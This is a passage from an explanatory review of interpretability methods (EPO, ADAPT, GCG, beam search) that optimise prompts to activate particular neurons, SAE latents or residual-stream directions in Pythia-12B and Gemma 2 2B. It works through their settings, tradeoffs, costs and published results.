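Thompson and colleagues call this a restart, though the surviving prompt keeps the improvements the search has made to it. The other points on the frontier briefly get much worse because the same prompt has to fill all of them. But within ten iterations, the population is typically substantially better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

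Since λr is never below 0.667, a restart never selects for activation alone. About 94% of draws are above 1, so restarts usually keep one of the more fluent prompts, and the slots with small λ then build up activation again.

### The full procedure

In pseudocode, with the published settings, the method is:

```
n = 12                  tokens in each prompt
iterations = 300
lambdas = 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18, 10.0
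children_per_slot = 32
k = 512                 tokens shortlisted at each position
restart_every = 30

score(lam, t) = f(t) - lam * C(t)

population = 8 prompts of n random tokens
archive    = the same 8 prompts

for step = 1 to 300:

    children = empty list
    for each slot s = 1 to 8:
        G = gradient of score(lambdas[s], population[s])
            with respect to the prompt's one-hot table
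        for each position i:
            shortlist[i] = the k tokens with the largest G(i, token)
        repeat 32 times:
            child = copy of population[s]
            i = random position
            child[i] = random token from shortlist[i]
            add child to children

    compute f and C for all 256 children
    add the children to archive

    for each slot s = 1 to 8:
        population[s] = the child with the highest
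                        score(lambdas[s], child)

    if step is a multiple of restart_every and step < 300:
        lam_r = random number between 0.667 and 6.0
        best  = member of population with the highest
                score(lam_r, member)
        population = 8 copies of best

return every prompt in archive for which no other prompt
       has both a higher f and a lower C
```

The eight values of λ run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.93 times the one before. With one slot, λ = 0 and no restarts, the procedure reduces to GCG.

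Thompson and colleagues don't mention an archive in their steps or explain how the eight slots fill up again after a restart. The simplest solution is to copy the survivor into every slot, and the copies soon diverge because each slot computes its gradient with a different λ. Thompson and colleagues also write that the shortlist contains the tokens with the gradients of greatest "magnitude". This has to mean the most positive gradients, since the goal is to raise the score and a large negative gradient marks a token that would lower it.

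A full run tests 300 × 256 = 76,800 children, about an eighth of the number needed to check every single-token swap in one prompt. With these settings, a run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. Forward passes account for nearly all the computation, because the model has to process every child.

The other settings depend on one another. With 512 tokens on the shortlist for each of 12 positions, a prompt has 6,144 shortlisted swaps, and one iteration tries only 32 of them. A shorter shortlist concentrates the search on the swaps with the best estimates. Thompson and colleagues report that cutting the shortlist length, k, to 32 made the search converge faster but gave significantly less fluent prompts. They suggest it would be better to start with a small k and raise it over time, so that the search finds a promising region quickly and then has enough options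 to keep improving.

They chose the values of λ for activations on about the same scale as cross-entropy. A neuron with activations in the hundreds would need larger values of λ or a rescaled f, because otherwise even the heaviest penalty would have little effect. When Cardoso and colleagues ran EPO on SAE latents in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, they used six slots with penalties from 0.1 to 15.

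Better settings than the published ones may exist, because Thompson and colleagues did not search for them systematically. They warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text when its settings are poor. They also left detailed study of the design to later work, so their paper doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from restarts and how much from the shared population.

### Choosing between two published prompts

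Two prompts that EPO found for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B illustrate the tradeoff between activation and fluency that λ controls. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" has a higher activation, 10.13, but also a higher cross-entropy, 7.68. Only the first could pass for part of a real sentence, though both end in "so for example".

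The second prompt has 2.79 more units of activation and 4.20 more nats of cross-entropy. The two scores are equal when

7.34 − 3.48λ = 10.13 − 7.68λ

which gives λ = 2.79 / 4.20 ≈ 0.66. The more fluent prompt wins at any higher λ, and the more activating one wins at any lower λ. The table applies this to the eight slots.

| λ of the slot | Score of "Use this to program…" | Score of "Longlowball…" | Prompt the slot would keep |
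|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.99 | 9.36 | "Longlowball…" |
| 0.19 | 6.67 | 8.65 | "Longlowball…" |
| 0.37 | 6.04 | 7.27 | "Longlowball…" |
| 0.72 | 4.84 | 4.60 | "Use this to program…" |
| 1.39 | 2.50 | −0.54 | "Use this to program…" |
| 2.68 | −2.00 | −10.47 | "Use this to program…" |
| 5.18 | −10.68 | −29.65 | "Use this to program…" |
| 10.0 | −27.46 | −66.67 | "Use this to program…" |

The choice changes between the third and fourth slots. With a single λ of 0.37, a researcher would have seen only the garbled prompt, and with 0.72 only the readable one. They could not have known from the neuron which value to use. If both prompts were in the population at a restart, the readable one would always be chosen, because even the lowest possible λr, 0.667, is just above the crossing point.

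Scores can be compared only within a row, not across values of λ. The score of −27.46 in the last slot is low because the penalty is large, not because the prompt has become bad.

### The Pareto frontier

What a run returns is a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating. Thompson and colleagues list fourteen prompts for this neuron, drawn from sixty separate runs, and these illustrate the idea well. One prompt has an activation of 6.29 at a cross-entropy of 3.49. It is not on the frontier because "Use this to program…" has a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. If the fourteen are treated as the results of one search, six of them form the frontier:

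| Cross-entropy | Activation | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.48 | 7.34 | "so for example" |
| 6.85 | 8.06 | "For exampl," |
| 6.96 | 8.45 | "example fo ple," |
| 7.25 | 8.85 | "for EX'd example" |
| 7.68 | 10.13 | "(so for example" |
| 8.16 | 10.16 | "example," |

The eight slots would select only the first and fifth of these prompts. The second, third and fourth are on the frontier, but they lie below the straight line between the first and the fifth. At a cross-entropy of 7.25, for example, the line is at an activation of 9.84, while the prompt reaches only 8.85. One of the two end points therefore scores better at every value of λ, so adding more values wouldn't help. Any score that is a weighted sum has this limitation. This is another reason to keep an archive, since a prompt below the line can still be useful to a reader.

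The last prompt in the table has the highest activation, but it would also be dropped. Its activation is 0.03 units higher than the fifth prompt's, but its cross-entropy is 0.48 nats higher, so it scores better only if λ is below about 0.06. The smallest λ in the published settings is 0.1. A researcher who wants the maximum activation can add a slot with λ = 0.

The most fluent prompts on the frontier can also be uninformative, because a heavy penalty on unlikely text favors predictable prompts even if they hardly activate the neuron. For one neuron in layer 27, the most fluent prompt on the frontier had an activation of −0.11. Such a prompt shows what kind of text the language model assigns high probability but almost nothing about the neuron, so a reader has to start with less fluent prompts that activate it more strongly.

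### How much cross-entropy is normal

Cross-entropies of 3.48 and 7.68 can be compared with those of 12-token slices of the Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. Thompson and colleagues found that these slices average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40. One standard deviation above it is 4.8, a perplexity of about 121, and two standard deviations above it is 5.9, a perplexity of about 365.

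These values are higher than those researchers usually report for language models because the slices are short. Every token in a 12-token text is near the beginning, so the model has very little context for it. Scores computed on longer prompts would need a different comparison.

Thompson and colleagues treat a cross-entropy below about 6 as normal for text. "Use this to program…" is slightly more predictable than the average slice of text, while the cross-entropy of "Longlowball…" is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, far outside the normal range.

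A prompt with a normal cross-entropy for the Pile may not be good English, because the Pile contains much besides careful prose, including code and web pages. EPO's prompt "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost exactly average, though few people would write it. Cross-entropy is also averaged over tokens, so a prompt with eleven ordinary tokens and one bizarre one can have the same score as a prompt with twelve mildly odd tokens.

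Very low values are also suspicious because, as Graham and colleagues note, they often come from a prompt that repeats the same word. Their benchmark counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human-written text. The upper limit is much looser than the one Thompson and colleagues use, and "Longlowball…" would pass it. Graham and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with people's fluency ratings on a subset of their prompts and found a correlation of 0.94. This supports cross-entropy as a measure of how natural a prompt looks, but it doesn't show whether natural-looking prompts are also more informative about the unit.

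### When a word spans two tokens

EPO's main known weakness is that it can get trapped because it changes one token at a time. According to Thompson and colleagues, this happens most easily when an important word consists of two tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits "kitten" into "kit" and "ten" and "puppy" into "pup" and "py", and that a neuron responds more strongly to "puppy". To get from "kitten" to "puppy", the search has to pass through "pupten" or "kitpy".

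Suppose the prompt with "kitten" has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, the prompt with "puppy" has 7 and 4, and the prompt with "pupten" has 5 and 5. In the slot with λ = 1.39, their scores are −0.56, 1.44 and −1.95. Changing both tokens of "kitten" would raise the score by 2, but changing only the first lowers it by 1.39. Each slot keeps the best of 256 children, so a child with "pupten" survives only if all the others score even lower.

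Swapping two tokens at once would avoid the problem, but there are too many possibilities for random sampling. A 12-token prompt has 66 pairs of positions, and with 512 shortlisted tokens at each position there are about 17.3 million double swaps, compared with 6,144 single swaps.

Slots with small λ help somewhat. At λ = 0.1, the extra nat cancels out only 0.1 units of activation, so "pupten" can survive there if it raises the activation by more than that. The next iteration may then replace "ten" with "py", and the slots with larger λ can take the finished word from the shared pool. Thompson and colleagues credit the range of λ values with helping the search escape local optima. But if half a word doesn't raise the activation, it has no advantage in any slot.

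They suggested letting the search insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. Thompson and Sklar have since added both operations, along with swaps that draw the new token from the language model's own predictions. These swaps help with words split across tokens, since "py" is a likely token after "pup" whatever its gradient. In the version of EPO that Cardoso and colleagues tested, prompts could be 8 to 15 tokens long. Half the changes were gradient-guided swaps, 20% were swaps drawn from predictions, 15% were insertions and 15% were deletions. Graham and colleagues had a second language model rewrite several tokens at a time.

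Results from the original version vary between runs, so it is safer to repeat the search from different random prompts. Sixty runs on the layer-10 neuron reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a single run that finds only weak prompts is poor evidence that a neuron has no strong ones.

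## What can such prompts show about a single neuron?

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in more detail than any other neuron. From the sixty runs of EPO mentioned above, they concluded that it responds to phrases that introduce an example. They list fourteen prompts, which are enough for a reader to check how well they support this conclusion.

### Differences between runs

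The maximum activation in the sixty runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The runs differed as much in their readable prompts. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation was 0 in one run and 8.6 in another.

Some of this spread probably comes from the starting prompt and some from random choices during the search. Cardoso and colleagues tested both by running GCG on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a sample weighted towards latents that had been hard for GCG. For each latent, they started three runs from one prompt written by a language model and three from one string of random tokens. The median gap between runs with identical starts was 20% of the activation of the latent's strongest dataset example. The model-written start beat the random one in 62% of cases, but with a single prompt of each kind, this is weak evidence about model-written starts in general.

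Repeating the search a few times makes a misleading result unlikely. If a third of all runs on some neuron get stuck at prompts unrelated to its strongest trigger, three runs will all get stuck this way about 4% of the time. It also helps that runs stuck in different places return different kinds of prompt, which is largely why Thompson and colleagues found a variety of phrases for this neuron.

### What each group of phrases adds

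Six of the fourteen prompts appear in the frontier table above. These are the other eight:

| Kind of phrase | End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "ex. if" | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| Ordinary | "(so if" | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| Ordinary | "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| Ordinary | "(i.e" | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| Spanish | "(* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| Misspelled | "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
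| Stacked | "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Stacked | "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |

The neuron seems to respond when the text is about to illustrate or spell out what it has just stated. It doesn't respond only to the word "example", since four of the ordinary phrases produce activations above 5 without containing it. The phrases also do more than introduce examples, since "i.e." restates something and "so if" introduces an imagined case.

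The neuron's high activation on "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example", counts against the idea that it detects particular English spellings, and Thompson and colleagues call the neuron bilingual. Their evidence is a single, badly garbled prompt whose cross-entropy is more than five standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. A French sentence with "par exemple" and a German one with "zum Beispiel" would be an easy further test. The German sentence would be more informative because "Beispiel" looks nothing like "example".

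The neuron also responds to misspellings of "example". A tokeniser usually breaks a misspelled word into unfamiliar fragments, so the trigger can't be one particular token. Either the layers below have already combined the fragments into something like "example", or the fragments themselves contribute. One prompt in the frontier table ends in "example fo ple,", and the stray "ple" after the complete word hints that fragments do contribute. "For exampl," reached an activation of 8.06, while "Exsample" barely passed 5. Thompson and colleagues also report strong reactions to "exmaple" and to "example" split across two lines, but give no activations for these.

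They present "exmaple" as a rare trigger that would take a very large corpus to find. It is a common typing error, so a large corpus surely contains it. But a list of the most strongly activating passages would include it only if it activated the neuron more than the correctly spelled phrases did, and even a long list might contain only "for example" and "e.g.".

The stacked prompts combine two or more of these phrases unnaturally. Thompson and colleagues call them adversarial and think that "example f.ie." exploits parts of the model that respond separately to "example" and to "i.e.". In their companion post, they report that it activates the neuron more than "f. example", "f.ex." or "i.e." does, although the model has probably never seen it in training. This fits the formula for a neuron's activation. If "example" and "i.e." each add something to the weighted sum w · r′, a text with both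 should score higher than one with either alone.

The published numbers are less clear. "Example f.ie." reached 7.43, hardly more than the 7.34 of the ordinary prompt that ends in "so for example". The prompt ending in "(ie example, if" scored well above the one ending in "(i.e" but only 0.19 above the one ending in "(so if". These prompts also differ in every word before the phrase. Those earlier words clearly matter, because they must account for the whole difference of 2.79 between the two prompts that end in "so for example", which is more than the gap between any two phrases in the ordinary group. Keeping the first eight tokens fixed and changing only the ending would test whether the effects of the phrases add up, and would take a handful of forward passes.

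The words before the phrase also show a pattern, which Thompson and colleagues do not discuss. Seven of the fourteen prompts have an open bracket before the phrase, and eight mention a quantity or a data field, such as a frequency, a percentage, a price, a phone number or a web domain. The neuron might therefore respond most strongly where instructions ask for a value and then illustrate it, as in "Enter the date (for example". But the pattern may also be a by-product of the method. Writers often put "e.g." and "i.e." in brackets, so the fluency penalty would favour a bracket whether or not it raises the activation. Thompson and colleagues also selected the fourteen prompts by hand.

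### Why the description holds only above 5

Thompson and colleagues found that prompts with activations above 5 almost always contained an example-related phrase, but many prompts below 5 had nothing to do with examples. The neuron is therefore polysemantic over most of its range, and the description in terms of examples fits only its highest activations. Such a threshold is specific to the neuron, and for a layer 3 neuron they also examined, even the prompts that activated it most strongly were a mixture.

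They found that when the neuron's activation is above 5, the text almost certainly introduces an example. This does not imply that text introducing an example will push the activation above 5. Suppose a page contains "for example" ten times, and the activation exceeds 5 at two of them and nowhere else. The finding would be correct for that page, but someone who used it to predict an activation above 5 at every "for example" would be wrong eight times out of ten. Prompts from a search cannot reveal these errors, because the search keeps only text that activates the neuron.

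Activations below 5 also affect the model. A neuron's contribution is proportional to its activation, so a hundred tokens with an activation of 2 contribute as much in total as twenty tokens with an activation of 10. Sixty searches for the maximum don't show how often the neuron reaches each level on ordinary text.

One way to test a description in both directions is to write new sentences from it and see how the neuron responds. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) did this for neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The method first splits the neuron's input-side weights into components, which the paper calls channels, and describes each one. The channels included one for expressions of time, one for negation and one for code that builds graphical interfaces. A language model then wrote sentences that should activate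 the neuron according to each description, along with neutral sentences that should not, and the researchers compared the neuron's highest activation on the two sets. For all four channels that the paper shows in detail, activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences (p < 0.05).

The test is limited because the two averages can differ significantly even when many matching sentences leave the neuron inactive, and because the researchers picked the four channels as representative. For the "example" neuron, it would be more useful to count how many new sentences raise its activation above 5, both with and without "for example". Relying on the strongest prompt can also miss other inputs that activate a neuron. The Gemma neuron's channels have little in common, so a search that reached its highest activation through negation might never return a prompt about time or code.

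### Finding out which tokens matter

A synthetic prompt has twelve tokens, and often only a few of them have anything to do with the neuron. Thompson and colleagues identify these by replacing one token at a time and measuring how the activation changes, a procedure called token attribution. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every possible replacement, exactly as in GCG and EPO, and choose 32 candidate tokens for each position.
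2. Run the model on the prompt with each candidate in place and record the neuron's activation.
3. At each position, note the largest and the smallest fall in activation among the 32 candidates.

In symbols, if a(t) is the activation on the original prompt and a(t, i, b) is the activation with token b at position i, then

largest fall at i = a(t) − min a(t, i, b)

smallest fall at i = a(t) − max a(t, i, b)

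where the minimum and maximum are over the 32 candidates. Thompson and colleagues draw the result as a coloured prompt with a bar at each token. Dark red means that the largest fall takes the activation almost to zero, and a tall bar means that the smallest fall is big. For twelve tokens the procedure needs 12 × 32 = 384 forward passes, half a percent of the number in a search.

An invented case shows why both quantities are useful. Suppose the prompt "Enter the number of guests (for example" gives a neuron an activation of 7.0, and that replacing three of its tokens has these effects:

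| Token replaced | Activation with the best candidate | Activation with the worst candidate | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guests" | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| "(" | 2.1 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| "example" | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

The word "guests" would be pale with a low bar, because no replacement makes much difference. The bracket would be dark with a tall bar, because the activation depends on this exact token in this place. "Example" would be dark with a low bar, because some replacements destroy the activation but at least one, perhaps "instance", works nearly as well. The activation therefore requires a word of this type, but not this particular word. No token can be pale with a tall bar, since the smallest fall in activation is never greater than the largest.

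A tall bar is stronger evidence than a pale token because the shortlist contains the tokens that are best for the activation according to the gradient. A token may be pale because all 32 candidates happened to be good substitutes, even though some other token in the vocabulary would have reduced the activation to nothing. When a bar is tall, even the candidates with the best estimates failed to keep the activation up, although the estimates are noisy and the shortlist may be missing a good substitute.

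Replacing one token at a time can also miss triggers when a prompt contains more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 7 whenever a prompt contains either "ie" or "example". If a prompt contains both, replacing either one leaves the activation at 7, so both tokens look irrelevant. Replacing them together solves this problem, which is most likely in stacked prompts.

Thompson and colleagues' paper shows attributions for neurons in layers 2, 3, 12 and 17 but not for the "example" neuron, where they would help determine whether the brackets and data fields matter. The procedure could also be applied to passages from a corpus, where it would remove much of the guesswork about which part of a passage activated the neuron.

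### Comparison with dataset examples

Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with the older method by scanning 500 million tokens of the Pile and keeping the 64 passages that activated the "example" neuron most. They plotted the activation and cross-entropy of these passages and of EPO's prompts. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for short pieces of ordinary text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than anything in the corpus. EPO also found prompts with much higher activations, but these had higher cross-entropies than the passages from the Pile.

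The gain at ordinary fluency is modest, and a higher activation doesn't by itself make a prompt more informative. All the ordinary phrases in the table above are common in a corpus as large as the Pile. Thompson and colleagues accept that dataset examples could have provided many of their insights about this neuron. They credit EPO with the stacked prompts, which they consider almost impossible to find in the training data. EPO's value for this neuron therefore depends largely on how much the stacked prompts reveal, which is still uncertain without controlled comparisons.

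EPO did not have the same advantage in another experiment in the same paper, where the targets were random directions in the residual stream. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 directions at each of seven layers, then used EPO and a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile to find text that aligned the residual stream with each direction. EPO got the best alignment when any text was allowed, but passages from the Pile tended to do slightly better than EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. A random direction is a different kind of target from a neuron, and it may not correspond to anything the model uses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that EPO beats a corpus on readable text, especially since the result for the "example" neuron came from sixty runs.

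### What a run costs

Forward passes account for most of the computation in both EPO and a corpus scan, so one can compare the two by counting tokens. One run of EPO processes 76,800 prompts, which contain 921,600 tokens. Scanning 500 million tokens therefore requires about as much forward computation as 540 runs. At 200 seconds each, those runs would take about 30 hours on the graphics card that Thompson and colleagues used.

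The scan, however, covers every neuron at once. The residual stream of Pythia-12B has 5,120 dimensions. If each layer has the usual four neurons per dimension, the model has 20,480 neurons per layer and about 737,000 in all. Running EPO once for each neuron would take about 4.7 years on the same card.

Since runs vary so much, a researcher would want several for each neuron, and the scan then pays off sooner:

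| Runs of EPO per neuron | Tokens per neuron | Number of neurons at which a scan costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 million | about 540 |
| 6 | 5.5 million | about 90 |
| 60 | 55.3 million | about 9 |

The sixty runs on the "example" neuron would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes if run one after another, and they processed about a ninth as many tokens as the scan. At that rate, EPO processes fewer tokens than the scan only when studying fewer than nine neurons.

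These figures are approximate. They leave out EPO's backward passes, which add only eight prompts per iteration to the 256 the model already has to process. They also don't account for graphics cards usually processing long passages more efficiently than 12-token prompts, so a real scan would probably take less than 30 hours. Many researchers can also share one scan. For the SAE latents they studied, Cardoso and colleagues took dataset examples from Neuronpedia, a public database, instead of running their own scan.

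Synthetic inputs make more sense when the target is something nobody has scanned for, such as a new direction in the residual stream or a particular combination of units, because a scan would then serve only that one target. Cardoso and colleagues see these cases as the main opportunity for synthetic inputs. Their runs took about 80 seconds each on a much smaller model, with no more than 50 iterations.

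### The same search on SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues expected EPO to be more useful on units that respond to a single concept, and suggested trying it on SAE latents. Shabalin and colleagues did so in 2024, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. The first tests were on GPT-2 Small. The dataset examples for one latent in layer 10 were about legalising or decriminalising something, and the first run of EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any of those examples did. The examples came from only about 3 million tokens, roughly 1/160 of the corpus Thompson and colleagues scanned, so their activations were easier to exceed.

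The group then studied latents in layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they used its dataset examples and an automatic explanation to form a quick impression of what it responded to, and compared this with prompts from EPO. The prompts mostly matched the impressions. One exception was a latent that had seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited. Its EPO prompts were mainly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first reading had probably been wrong.

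The disagreement shows that a second kind of evidence can expose a hasty description, but it does not show that the new description is correct. SAE latents can be polysemantic too, so the dataset examples and synthetic prompts may reflect two different things that activate the same latent. The group does not report testing either description on new sentences, as was done for the Gemma neuron.

They also noticed that many latents seemed to depend on only a few tokens just before the token where the activation was measured. One such latent responded to warnings about explicit material. For latents like this, a heavier fluency penalty easily made the 20-token prompts more readable, but the added text did not help explain the latent. It filled out the required 20 tokens with words that were likely under the language model, so any theme in it would reflect the language model and not the latent.

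Other stray words came from the quantity that the search was maximising. One latent responded to repetitions of the same token, but one of its strongest prompts also contained the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. The researchers had maximised the dot product of the residual stream with the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds when it reconstructs its input, rather than the latent's own activation. Adding that direction to the residual stream makes certain next tokens more likely, probably including "shenan". The researchers guess that the search chose the fragment for this reason and that it has nothing to do with what activates the latent. A search for a neuron's strongest input avoids this mistake because it can maximise the activation that the model itself computes.

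The fluency penalty had a similar effect at the start of prompts. With no text before it, Gemma assigned high probability to a few odd fragments, such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", and the search kept putting these first because they lowered the cross-entropy. The group solved this by placing the standard opening of a user's message before every prompt, so that the model predicted the first word from a more normal context.

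## Does finding a strongly activating prompt get harder in deeper layers?

A search for a neuron's strongest input can miss the texts that activate the neuron most, or it can find them without making clear what the neuron does. Only the first is a failure of the search, and researchers can measure it without interpreting any prompts. Two groups have measured it at several depths, though neither did so for neurons. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that matched random directions in Pythia-12B, and Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activated SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B.

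### What counts as a strong activation in a given layer

Activation scales differ between layers. Cardoso and colleagues looked up the strongest dataset examples for 50 latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that activations were typically much higher in later layers. An activation of 40 could therefore be a strong result in an early layer but a weak one in a later layer.

One solution is to compare the prompt's activation with that of random text, which shows how much the search achieved. Another is to divide the prompt's activation by that of the strongest dataset example, which gives the activation ratio. The ratio is better at exposing failures, because a value below 1 means the corpus contains a text that produces a stronger activation than the search's result. That text may be longer than the search allowed, however. A latent that responds to the subject of a whole paragraph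 may need more than the ten or so tokens that Cardoso and colleagues allowed in their searches.

### Random directions in Pythia-12B

For their experiment with random directions, Thompson and colleagues drew 50 vectors at each of layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. They standardised the 5,120 entries of the residual stream, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and took the dot product with the random vector v:

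a = ((x − μ) / σ) · v

The alignment a is large when the standardised residual stream points in the same direction as v. The prompt search maximises a instead of the neuron's activation, although the model does not compute a.

Some vectors are much easier to match than others. To remove this difference, Thompson and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens and recorded the mean and standard deviation of their alignment with each vector. They then expressed every result as

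z = (a − mean for random prompts) / (standard deviation for random prompts)

If random prompts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, a prompt that reaches 77 has a z of 7.5.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that finding a z of 7.5 by random sampling would take about a trillion draws from a normal distribution. A normal distribution implies about 30 trillion, and 1,024 samples are too few to tell whether alignments follow that distribution so far from the mean. A more useful baseline is the best of 76,800 random prompts, since EPO tests that many. If alignments were normally distributed, that prompt would have a z of about 4.3.

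EPO's advantage over a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile disappeared once its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, though the two methods' distributions were then broadly similar. EPO also needed more computation. Running it once for each of the 350 vectors at the published settings processes about 323 million tokens, over three times as many as the scan, and takes more than 19 hours on one graphics card.

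Readable prompts were less aligned than the best prompts. Among EPO prompts within three standard deviations of the best one, the most fluent had about the same range of cross-entropies as text from the Pile. If a vector's best prompt has a z of 7.5, its readable prompt could have a z as low as about 4.5.

EPO raised the alignment far above that of random prompts at all seven layers. The gain was much smaller in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones, so this experiment does not support the idea that searches get steadily harder with depth.

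Thompson and colleagues do not explain the dip. Perhaps EPO got stuck more often in the middle layers, or perhaps no 12-token text matches a random direction well there. The dip could also come from the measure, because z is lower in any layer where activations on random prompts vary more. Scanning the Pile and reporting results for each layer would help distinguish these explanations. If the best passages had a much higher z than EPO's prompts in the middle layers only, EPO's search would be the cause of the dip.

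The experiment also stops at layer 28 of 36, so it does not cover the last fifth of the model, where depth might have the greatest effect.

### Beam search

GCG and EPO begin with a complete prompt and swap its tokens. Beam search builds the prompt from left to right instead. Sadasivan and colleagues used it in 2024 in BEAST, a method for attacking chat models. Cardoso and colleagues reduced BEAST to its core and aimed it at latents:

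1. Start with a set of very short prompts, called the beam.
2. For each prompt, draw several likely next tokens from the language model's own predictions, and make one longer copy of the prompt with each.
3. Run the model on all the copies and keep those that activate the latent most.
4. Repeat until the prompts are long enough.

The beam held 128 prompts, and each produced 32 copies, for a total of 4,096 copies per step and about 41,000 for a ten-token prompt. The search needs no gradients, and a single run of the model gives both a copy's activation and the predictions for its next token.

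Beam search has a weakness when activation is measured at the last token, because each added token moves the point of measurement. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "magnet". After the first "magnet", the search can keep the activation high only by adding another, so it ends with "magnet magnet magnet". Changing the words before a single "magnet" might have activated the latent more strongly, but a search that only adds to the end cannot do that.

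### How ADAPT works

ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, uses beam search to find promising prompts and then improves them with swaps. It begins with 5,000 one-token sequences and runs three separate beam searches, each with a beam of 30 prompts and 32 copies of every prompt. The searches add tokens at the end of a prompt and also insert tokens at random positions, drawn from the model's predictions for that position, so they can change the text before the trigger. They return the best prompts from any step, so some may be shorter than the target of ten tokens.

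The second stage lasts 25 iterations. In each one, ADAPT chooses between two kinds of change with equal probability and makes 32 changed copies of every prompt. The first kind is the gradient-guided swap from GCG, with 512 shortlisted tokens per position. The second samples a new token from the model's predictions at that position given the text before it. If a prompt is still too short, it inserts the token instead of replacing one. The second kind needs no backward pass, so ADAPT can carry 20 prompts into those iterations, compared with 10 into the gradient-guided ones.

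The three groups of prompts remain separate in the second stage. Each group has two slots reserved for its best prompts so far. The remaining slots, 4 or 14 depending on the kind of change, go to the copies that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its proportional share. These limits prevent one successful prompt from filling the whole population with its variants, which tends to happen in EPO. ADAPT also always keeps each group's best prompt, whereas EPO replaces all its prompts with their children at every iteration.

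The fluency penalty comes in gradually. At iteration t, its weight is

λₜ = λmax / (1 + exp(−s · (t − tmid)))

and the score of a prompt with activation a and cross-entropy C is

a − λₜ · max(0, C − τ)

Here tmid is the iteration at which the weight rises fastest, s determines how suddenly it rises, and prompts with a cross-entropy below τ are not penalized. Cardoso and colleagues set λmax to 3. If tmid were 12 and s were 0.5, the weight would be about 0.01 at the first iteration, 1.5 at the twelfth and almost 3 at the last. The search could then pass through unreadable prompts early on and be penalized heavily for them only near the end. Beam search tends to produce likely text even without the penalty, since it draws its tokens from the model's predictions.

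### Six layers of Gemma 2 2B

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents, 81 from each of layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25. The model's 26 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 25 is the last. The latents come from SAEs that Google released for the residual stream.

Cardoso and colleagues sorted the first 1,000 latents of each layer by how often they are active, how sharply their activation is concentrated on one token, and how many different tokens trigger them. They divided each scale into three ranges and sampled latents from each of the 27 combinations. They report taking four latents per combination, but their sample of 81 per layer corresponds to three.

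Besides the activation ratio, they recorded where a prompt would rank among the latent's 15 strongest dataset examples. A rank of 1 means the prompt beats all 15, and 16 means it beats none. Both measures ignore fluency. For each pair of methods, the table shows which one reached the higher activation more often, and on what share of latents.

| Methods compared | Higher activation more often | Share of latents |
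|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | ADAPT | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | ADAPT | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | ADAPT | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | GCG | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | GCG | 56.4% |
| BEAST and EPO | BEAST | 50.2% |

ADAPT's average activation ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers. Its lead over GCG was statistically significant (p < 10⁻²⁸).

Among the older methods, GCG had the highest ratios in the first layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. BEAST failed on many of the early-layer latents on which GCG succeeded, which suggests that the two methods have different weaknesses. ADAPT combines the two techniques, and its ratios varied less with depth than GCG's did.

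A falling ratio could mean that a method gets worse in late layers, or that the dataset examples there are harder to beat. Harder examples can't be the full explanation, because the order of GCG and BEAST changes across layers even though both are compared with the same examples. ADAPT also succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, so strong short prompts existed for those latents and GCG missed them. GCG rarely succeeded where ADAPT failed.

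The comparison is less reliable as a general ranking of methods, because Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT around failures they had seen on this task but ran the other methods at sensible default settings. The methods also tested different numbers of prompts. BEAST could test about 41,000 per latent, while GCG and EPO, with 50 iterations and 32 copies of each of six prompts, would have tested 9,600. For EPO, that is an eighth of the number Thompson and colleagues used, so its poor results here are weak evidence of how it would perform in a full run.

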